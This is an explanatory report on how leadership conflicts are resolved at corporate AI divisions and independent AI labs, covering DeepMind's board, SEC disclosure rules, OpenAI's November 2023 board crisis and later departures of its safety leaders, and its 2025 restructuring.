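# How leadership conflicts end in corporate AI divisions and at independent AI labs

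## Who can remove an AI leader, and who has to be told

A leadership conflict at an AI developer is a dispute over strategy, safety, conduct or authority that changes, or was meant to change, a leader's post or powers. Some end in a board vote or a dismissal, others in a reorganization, a new title or a resignation. They happen in AI divisions and at independent labs. An AI division, such as Alphabet's Google DeepMind or Microsoft AI, is a group inside a larger company, the parent, whose management appoints the division's head. An independent lab, such as OpenAI or Thinking Machines Lab, may have large investors, but no larger operating company owns it.

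A common impression is that parent companies settle leadership conflicts quietly while independent labs have public crises. If so, this is partly because the head of a division and the head of a lab answer to different people, and the law requires only some of those people to tell the public what they have done.

### Delegated authority and board authority

The head of a corporate AI division gets their authority from the parent company's chief executive, who can take a team away from them, appoint a new boss above them or remove them from the post. The chief executive can do any of this with an internal memo and doesn't need a vote of the parent's board.

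Directors have some say over the terms of a departure. The charter of Alphabet's *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee* requires this board committee to approve any termination agreement with the chief executive or a member of senior management. The committee may consider misconduct, or allegations of it, when deciding what the person gets afterwards. So if an AI chief counts as senior management, a few directors will see the exit package, but this gives them only a weak check on the departure itself.

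The chief executive of an independent lab reports to the board, and a majority of directors can dismiss him or her. But the board may be unable to enforce that decision without support from investors and employees. Investors can withhold the next round of funding. Employees own shares or options that may lose value if the leader goes, and they can threaten to leave together. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but could not keep him out. Some labs are under founder control, meaning that one founder holds enough votes or board power to decide alone. The board cannot remove that founder against his or her will, and everyone below the founder can be removed about as easily as the head of a corporate division.

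Leaders below the top post are exposed in the same way, even in labs with a strong board. A head of safety research at an independent lab usually reports to the chief executive or another executive, who can move or close the team without asking the directors. A comparison between labs and divisions is fair only if the leaders hold similar posts.

### DeepMind's own board

A subsidiary is a separate company with its own directors, so the head of an AI division set up as one might seem to answer to a board other than the parent company's. DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in January 2014, is a good test case because British companies must publish their accounts and the names of their directors.

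Six directors left the board of DeepMind Technologies Limited on 24 January 2014, according to Companies House, the UK's official company register. They were the founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the investors Luke Nosek and Jaan Tallinn, and an executive, Bart Swanson. Three people replaced them the same day. Kenneth Yi, an attorney, gave the address of Google's headquarters in California, and Graham Law gave that of Google's Dublin office. Daniel Brunton, a solicitor, gave the London address of the law-firm company that serves as DeepMind's secretary. Three more directors joined in later years, all with the Dublin address. None of these six new directors has a registered occupation that suggests research. Hassabis continued to run the lab for more than a decade without a seat on its statutory board.

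The register lists the directors' addresses and occupations but not their employers, so it doesn't show whether they all worked for the parent. It is fair to infer that Yi and the Dublin directors did, but Brunton, who left in 2016, probably did not.

By 2024 the board had shrunk to two people, Yi and Valentine Bohan, a business executive in Dublin. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year, they delegated operational decisions to management. Management sent information on research collaborations and compliance to both Alphabet's board and DeepMind's directors. Other Alphabet companies employed DeepMind's researchers and charged it £1,012 million for staff and related costs. DeepMind's turnover of £1,325 million was payment for research it did for the rest of the group.

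The ownership chain also keeps DeepMind's board from defying Google. DeepMind Technologies belongs to DeepMind Holdings, whose directors, according to Companies House, are Yi again and Paul Manicle, a regional controller in Dublin. Alphabet is the ultimate parent. CompTrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, which reproduces the register data, lists the controlling shareholder as having the right to appoint and remove DeepMind's directors. A director who sided with the lab against Google could therefore lose the seat at once. This is the background to the talks from 2015 to 2021 in which DeepMind's leaders sought an independent board inside Google.

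The company is also separate from the AI division, so management can reorganize the division without affecting the company. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. The merger changed who led what across Google's AI research, but the accounts cover it in two sentences, the second of which is that it had no impact on the company's operations.

The head of a corporate AI division can win concessions without a vote if good researchers would leave with them. DeepMind's accounts list a failure by the group to attract and retain talent among its principal risks. This leverage is hard to measure from outside until a leader uses it.

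### What a listed company must report

Companies with shares listed in the United States must report certain events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Item 5.02 covers the departure of directors and certain officers, and the SEC's *Form 8-K* sets very different rules for the two groups.

Companies must disclose the most when a director leaves over a disagreement. If a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must briefly describe the circumstances in a public filing. It must do the same if a director is removed for cause. The filing must include any letter the director wrote about the matter. The company must also show the director its account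 by the day of filing and give them a chance to respond, and any response becomes public too.

The SEC's staff read "disagreement" broadly. In guidance that PwC reproduces, they cite a 2007 case against Hewlett-Packard to show that objecting to how a chairman and board dealt with a director accused of leaking counts as a disagreement about the company's practices. A director of a listed parent company who resigned over how management had treated its safety researchers could reasonably argue that this, too, was a disagreement about practices.

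Companies have to disclose much less about departing officers. When the chief executive, the president or the principal financial, accounting or operating officer retires, resigns or loses the post, the company must report the departure and its date, but not the reason. The same minimum applies to anyone who performs similar functions, to the "named executive officers" and to directors who leave without a disagreement. The staff of the SEC (2017) explain in their guidance on the form that only a decision to resign has to be reported, not discussions about a possible resignation. Companies may disclose more. Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures*, which covers filings from 2016 to 2018, found that the amount of information "varies greatly", particularly for executives.

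This list does not include any AI job title. An AI chief who does none of the listed jobs can be covered only as a named executive officer, which requires being both an executive officer and among the best paid. The SEC's *§ 240.3b–7* (2012), usually called Rule 3b-7, defines an executive officer as the president, a vice president in charge of a principal business unit, division or function, or anyone else who makes policy for the company. Officers of a subsidiary may count if they make policy for the parent. At a large company, according to *Are You an Officer?* (2025), a guide from the US law firm Cooley, the named executive officers are the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executive officers at year end, plus up to two people who would have qualified if they had still been in post.

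On a plain reading of Rule 3b-7, the head of a major AI division looks like an executive officer, but the companies have not read it that way, at least in their published lists. Microsoft's *Information About Our Executive Officers* names seven people as of 30 July 2025, including the chiefs of marketing and human resources, but not Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind founder who was by then chief executive of Microsoft AI. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that goes to shareholders before their annual vote, omits Hassabis from its officers' profiles. It profiles Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief; Ruth Porat, the chief investment officer; Philipp Schindler, who runs the sales business; and Kent Walker, the chief legal officer. The same four received equity awards that Alphabet (2026) reported under Item 5.02 that April. Together with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, they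 would fill the five regular places for named executive officers.

Based on those lists, Item 5.02 did not require either company to report that it had replaced its AI chief, or why. The rule could cover an AI chief at another company, or in another year, if the company counted the post among its executive officers and paid its holder enough.

The gap is widest when a leader keeps a title but others take over the teams. SEC staff have said that a company that reassigns its principal operating officer's responsibilities without changing the title has terminated that officer for the purposes of Item 5.02 and must file. Investors in a listed company therefore have a right to know when this happens to its operating chief, but not when it happens to the person who runs its AI research, unless Item 5.02 already covers that person.

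Even if the subsidiary registered its own securities, Item 5.02 would not require it to disclose its leader's removal, because the item exempts wholly owned subsidiaries of companies that already report to the SEC.

### Where there is no such filing

An independent lab whose securities are unregistered does not have to file Form 8-K. If its directors resign over a matter of principle and explain why in a letter, the lab does not have to file the letter publicly. If the lab listed on a stock market, Item 5.02 of the form would apply to its directors and chief executive, even though it does not apply to the head of a comparable division inside Alphabet or Microsoft.

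British filings give the dates when directors join and leave a board, but not the reasons. The entries for the six directors who left DeepMind's board in January 2014 would look the same if the founders had resigned in protest. Manicle, later a director of the holding company, joined and left the board of DeepMind Technologies on the same day in November 2015, with no reason given. None of the founders was a director after the sale, so the filings would not show any later changes to their jobs.

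### Exit, voice and the weight of evidence

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard terms for what an unhappy member of an organization can do, which is leave ("exit") or object from inside ("voice"). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organization loses its best critics. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers had switched to trucks. A safety-minded leader, one who wants binding limits, resources or oversight for the sake of AI safety or ethics, has the same problem. Resigning may draw attention to the dispute, but it ends the leader's access to the decisions involved.

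Because the filings contain so few reasons, the reasons have to come from other sources, which vary widely in quality. Sworn testimony and documents from the time are the best of these. A witness under oath risks prosecution for lying and usually faces questions from the other side, and an email sent before the break records what someone was willing to write before they had a story to defend. Neither is neutral, though. Litigants pick the documents that help them, and a memo in which one executive accuses another proves only that the accusation was made.

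Statements from named people rank next. Others can contradict these statements, and the speakers can suffer for a false one, but they also have reputations, shares and sometimes a new company to protect. Unnamed sources rank last because a reader cannot tell what they saw or what they want. They still matter, because people who have signed agreements not to criticize a former employer may talk only anonymously. Several unnamed sources who agree independently are stronger evidence than one, but five articles that rely on the same anonymous person count as a single source.

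A company's on-the-record announcement that a leader is "transitioning" to a new role is good evidence of the new title and the date, but very weak evidence of the cause. A polite announcement is better for the leader whether they wanted to go or management pushed them out, and the company wants to keep the remaining staff calm and stay out of court. The announcement would read the same in either case, so the wording isn't evidence of which one happened. Assuming that every transition is a disguised firing would be as careless as taking the announcement at face value, since some leaders do get tired or want to go back to research.

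The order of events gives better clues, including whether the leader's teams moved before or after the announcement, whether a successor was already in place, and whether management had refused a request from the leader. A leader who lost most of a division six months before announcing a decision to leave was probably pushed, though handing over the division may have been the leader's own idea.

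## OpenAI, November 2023: a board removes its chief executive and reverses itself

In 2023 OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal power over its chief executive, Sam Altman, because no investor could vote the directors out. The directors dismissed him on 17 November. Within five days they had agreed to rehire him, and three of the four who had removed him were leaving the board. The conflict is unusually well documented because Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, later sued OpenAI and Altman, and lawyers in the case questioned many of the people involved under oath.

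### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, when it needed more money than donors would give, it set up a for-profit company that could sell stakes to investors and kept the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., in charge. The for-profit's operating agreement warned investors that the company had no obligation to make a profit and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), but had only a minority stake and no board seat.

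The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, which OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 described as building AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes OpenAI's later restructuring, calls this a legally enforceable duty to favor the public over investors. On that reading, the directors could lawfully dismiss a chief executive who was harming the mission, even if the dismissal cost investors money.

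Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in 2018. In recorded testimony covered by Piedmont Exedra, she said this structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors but relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman worked at OpenAI, as did its president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Helen Toner, were independent directors, meaning they were neither employees nor representatives of an owner. None of the three held equity in OpenAI. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

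The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board did not give a vote count when it announced Altman's removal. But a majority required four of the six directors, and Brockman did not know what the others were planning, so Sutskever and all three independent directors must have voted for it.

Those four votes would have been a minority earlier in 2023, when the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd all left during the year. Sutskever had been waiting for such a change. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his questioning on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman.

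In the autumn Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by charging that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever said "Termination." He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

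Sutskever's alliance with Toner was recent. In October 2023 she published an article that, as he remembered it, praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. According to press accounts, Altman reduced Sutskever's role that month, which would have given Sutskever a personal grievance as well.

### The five days

The directors dismissed Altman on a video call around noon in California on Friday, 17 November, and told the public within about an hour. In a notice on OpenAI's website, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to lose the chair but stay on as president.

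He quit that afternoon, TheWrap reported in *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. Three senior researchers also left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. In its first public response, Microsoft said that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was less calm in private. He later testified that he had received no warning and that a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was the largest investor, Courthouse News reported. By Saturday he had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for the people leaving OpenAI, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*, which cites trial documents. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return.

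Over the same weekend, the directors considered merging with Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI leaders, and letting Anthropic's leaders run the combined company. Sutskever testified that he joined a call with Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended quickly. He said he was unhappy about the proposal and recalled that, of the directors, Toner liked it most, but he did not know which side had made the first approach. Toner publicly disputed his account after the transcript came out, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

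On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, whom the board had put in charge two days earlier, was by then working to bring both men back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

Microsoft announced on Monday, 20 November, that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company. The same day, OpenAI employees threatened in a letter to resign en masse unless the board resigned. Eventually, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed it. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologized for his part in the board's decision.

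Shear soon threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday the board decided to rehire Altman, and he returned as chief executive on 22 November.

Both sides made concessions. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman and Taylor set out these arrangements in their messages to staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, where Altman also wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

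### Why the vote did not hold

The board kept its legal authority throughout. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors were a majority of the four remaining members, so they could have kept Shear, or found someone else, and let the staff leave. Employees' shares, Microsoft's resources and the board's silence could each help explain why they chose not to.

Many employees had a financial reason to want the crisis over. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the press reported that week that the sale was at risk. It went ahead after Altman returned. But moving to Microsoft would have endangered the value of those shares, so signing the letter made financial sense only if employees expected the board to give way or Microsoft to compensate them. An employee who cared only about the share price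 could also have supported any chief executive who could keep the company together.

Lawyers questioned Sutskever, one of the signers, under oath about his motives. He testified that on the day after the firing he was not worried about losing his equity, but his lawyer told him not to say what it was worth. At the trial he put his stake at about $5 billion in November 2025 and $7 billion in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). With that much at stake, he isn't a neutral witness on whether money influenced him. The directors without equity held out longer than he did, which fits the financial explanation, but they also didn't have to work alongside the staff every day.

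Microsoft's job offer mattered more than its money and computing power because it made the staff's threat to leave together believable. The money and computing power had not stopped the board from acting, and on Friday the company had publicly accepted Murati. Skilled researchers who leave one at a time can find work, but they lose their colleagues and the computers they need. Microsoft could offer both, and Altman later wrote that it had been "ready to welcome all of us" if he could not return. Nadella testified that he did not want the staff to start a separate company or recruiters to hire them away one by one.

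Nadella also said publicly of OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them." He later said in court that he was reassuring customers that products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant would keep working, The American Bazaar reported. Directors could just as easily have taken this to mean that Microsoft could carry on without them. Nobody knows how many employees would have moved, because the board gave way first.

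By refusing to explain itself, the board lost support among people who might have listened. Nadella could not get clear reasons from the directors and guessed that jealousy or poor communication was behind the firing. Even Shear, whom the directors had chosen, wanted evidence. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

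The directors had evidence, but most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo had come from Murati, and publishing them would have exposed her as a source while she was running the company. That may be one reason they stayed silent, though this is an inference.

A fuller explanation would probably not have saved the board's decision. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, since they had assembled it. Yet within three days Murati was working for Altman's return and Sutskever had signed the staff letter. If the evidence could not keep them on the board's side, it probably would not have persuaded hundreds of employees who feared for their company. A fuller explanation might still have kept Shear's support, and it would have made it harder for Nadella to attribute the firing to jealousy.

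The board had also prepared badly. It had no permanent successor ready and had not made sure that its interim chief executive would support the removal. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

During the crisis, the executives told the board that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her argument had some basis in OpenAI's structure, because the directors owed their duty to the mission and the for-profit company was only a means to it. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. According to Calcalist, he told the court that he had acted to stop the company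 from being destroyed. The directors' last option was to let the staff leave, and in the end the independent directors would not do that either.

The consumer group Public Citizen later asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company now had "effective control" of the nonprofit meant to govern it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI's position after a restructuring in October 2025 is that the nonprofit remains in control (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

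### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation that Altman had accepted. In December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing the findings, but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The lawyers concluded that the board's public notice accurately described its decision and its reasons. They also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

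The findings partly supported each side. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, and Taylor told reporters that it had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). WilmerHale also found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important partners, that it had not let Altman answer its concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct doesn't require it. They leave open whether Altman misled the directors, since trust can break down even if nobody lied.

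The committee was not an ideal judge, because Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and Taylor had told staff that the board was "thrilled" to have him. After the review, the full board expressed confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it. Outsiders cannot check the findings against the interviews.

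### What the witnesses knew at first hand

Toner gave her fullest public explanation in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board about matters such as the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. The lawsuit later produced sworn accounts, starting with Sutskever's deposition, which became public in November 2025. The jury heard from the main participants in May 2026.

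Murati, McCauley and Toner described similar behavior by Altman. Murati testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Toner said there had been no single cause and that the concern was "a pattern of behavior", according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026).

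These four accounts overlap, so they do not separately confirm every charge. Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision, and Sutskever relied heavily on Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took him through the memo and showed how much of it he had never checked. For instance, he wrote that Altman had lost his earlier job running the startup investor Y Combinator for similar behavior. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he did not ask Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's claim about Brockman's departure from a former employer without asking Brockman, saying of the failure to check, "didn't occur to me".

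Some of the evidence was first-hand, however. Murati described how Altman had treated her, and Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. McCauley and Toner could speak directly about what Altman had told the board. Sutskever said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

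The witnesses also had their own interests. Sutskever and Murati both later founded competing labs. But Sutskever still held his stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had reasons not to damage it. Some headlines also went further than his testimony. Reuters reported that he spent about a year gathering evidence, but in the deposition he said he had considered the removal for at least a year and had collected the screenshots at the directors' request.

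### Candor and safety

The complaints against Altman mainly concerned his honesty, his treatment of executives and his resistance to board oversight. In these accounts, the directors did not remove him for refusing a particular safety limit. During the week of the firing, press reports based on unnamed sources linked it to a research project called Q*, whose progress had supposedly alarmed some staff. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, which counts against that explanation.

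Some of the complaints about Altman's candor involved safety. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior executive who handled legal matters, on sending GPT-4 Turbo to OpenAI's deployment safety board. Musk's lawyers contended at the trial that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required.

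The evidence for this in the deposition is weak. The screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and he admitted that he hadn't really known whether Altman supported or opposed one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Musk's lawyers had the facts right.

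If the allegation was true, the directors' problem went beyond one model, because they relied on the chief executive to tell them which safety checks the company had done and could not oversee safety if he misled them. McCauley testified that she doubted the nonprofit board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The loss of trust could therefore have mattered for safety even if WilmerHale was right that no safety concern prompted the decision.

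### Altman's account

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said there had been "misunderstandings", criticized how the board handled his removal, and said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" that he had not seen coming, Quartz (2026) reported, and said the board had told him little beyond the claim that he had not been candid.

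Altman's complaint about the process has support from people who were not on his side. WilmerHale found that the directors had not given him a chance to respond, and Sutskever, who wanted him gone, agreed that they had rushed. Altman was more guarded about his honesty in general. Asked under cross-examination whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also acknowledged hearing people say that business associates had called him a liar.

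On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had brought his claims too late. It did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board.

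## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: safety leaders leave without a board fight

Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, and until he lost his board seat in November 2023, he could also vote on who ran the company. After that, OpenAI's safety research managers all worked under executives and had no board vote, like their counterparts at Google and Microsoft. Many have since left, some after open disagreements with management, but there are no reports of a board vote over any of these departures.

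### The end of Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, a former DeepMind researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Some press accounts, including Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, describe this as 20% of the company's total computing power, which would have been a much larger promise because OpenAI was adding chips quickly.

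OpenAI does not seem to have kept even the smaller promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never came close to 20% and that management repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" but gave no figure.

The team had started to lose people before its leaders left. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever, later said in a podcast interview that the "leak" was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, which he considered normal practice at the time. He had also sent the board a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI denied firing him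 for raising concerns.

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within hours of each other on 14 May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI under Altman and his colleagues. But he had tried to remove Altman six months earlier and later stood by his criticism under oath, so his friendly message is poor evidence of why he left.

Leike explained three days later that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. He wanted more work on security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of AI on society, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian account based on CNBC's reporting. Altman replied that Leike was right and the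 company had a lot more to do.

OpenAI closed Superalignment that same week, less than a year after announcing it, and said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

Leike had little leverage in this leadership conflict over resources, because management, which had promised the computing power, could withhold it without asking the directors. In November 2023, employees had threatened to resign together, but the safety staff left a few at a time, so OpenAI never had to choose between meeting their demands and losing them all at once. Transformer counted eight departures of people known for their concerns about AI safety between February and May 2024.

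### The exit agreements

When Leike spoke out, OpenAI's exit paperwork discouraged departing employees from criticizing the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April, said he gave up equity to be free to do so. He had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people.

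On 17 May 2024, the day Leike published his criticism, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad power to take back employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they make it harder to believe that he did not know about the provision.

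Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released people who had already signed the clause, unless the obligation was mutual. In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

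The threat was strong partly because OpenAI was not publicly traded. A Google researcher can usually sell vested Alphabet shares on the open market. OpenAI's employees depended on sales the company arranged, so even those who kept their equity needed the company's cooperation to sell it. In this respect, an unlisted independent lab can put more pressure on a departing critic than a listed parent company can.

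### What the 2025 restructuring put in writing

On 28 May 2024, shortly after Superalignment closed, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The restructuring that OpenAI proposed that December could have eliminated the committee or removed much of its power.

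In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a charity working on health care, education and science. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operated and held assets, both supervise charities. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025.

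The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is called OpenAI Group. The Foundation's board alone appoints the Group's directors. Either the Foundation's board or the Group's shareholders can remove them, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove a director and cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the Foundation's power to replace directors but doesn't mention the shareholders' power to remove them.

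The shareholders' power is new but hard to use against the Foundation's wishes. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's stock, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors 47%. If votes followed those stakes, opponents of the Foundation would have needed about nine-tenths of the stock it did not own, including Microsoft's.

The Foundation keeps its special rights only while it holds a particular class of stock. Its own board decides whether to give that stock up, according to the agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI. The other conditions in that agreement mostly match those in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The most important ones are:

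- On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. It has an "effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security actions and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the Group, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
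- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must stay off the Group's board.
- A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, though the Group's board decides who qualifies.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the Group's mission, among other things. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

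None of these conditions protects the people who do the safety work. OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement does not require notice when management closes a safety team or replaces its leader. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which would not normally include a change of research managers. If the attorneys general knew about such changes, they could ask about them at their meetings with executives.

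The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. His reasoning overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors tried to impose their judgment, although their defeat supports his doubts about their power.

Kolter's later testimony in Musk's lawsuit suggests that the committee has some influence. He said it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions had delayed others. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But he did not explain when or why the committee intervened, so it is hard to tell how much these delays hurt OpenAI. The document that defines the committee's powers is also unpublished.

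The two boards still have mostly the same members. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. The other is Kolter, and the remaining nine Foundation directors also sit on the Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of how OpenAI has kept to the agreement.

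### The exits of 2026

OpenAI continued to close and merge safety teams after disbanding its Superalignment team. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year later, according to Gizmodo. Not every such departure is a leadership conflict; Brundage, for example, said he wanted to work on AI policy from outside the industry, with more freedom to publish.

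In February 2026 OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its stated mission. It reassigned the team's seven employees and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist", as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. Achiam resigned in early July. These events are consistent with management having sidelined him, but also with his having wanted a different job and then found a better one elsewhere.

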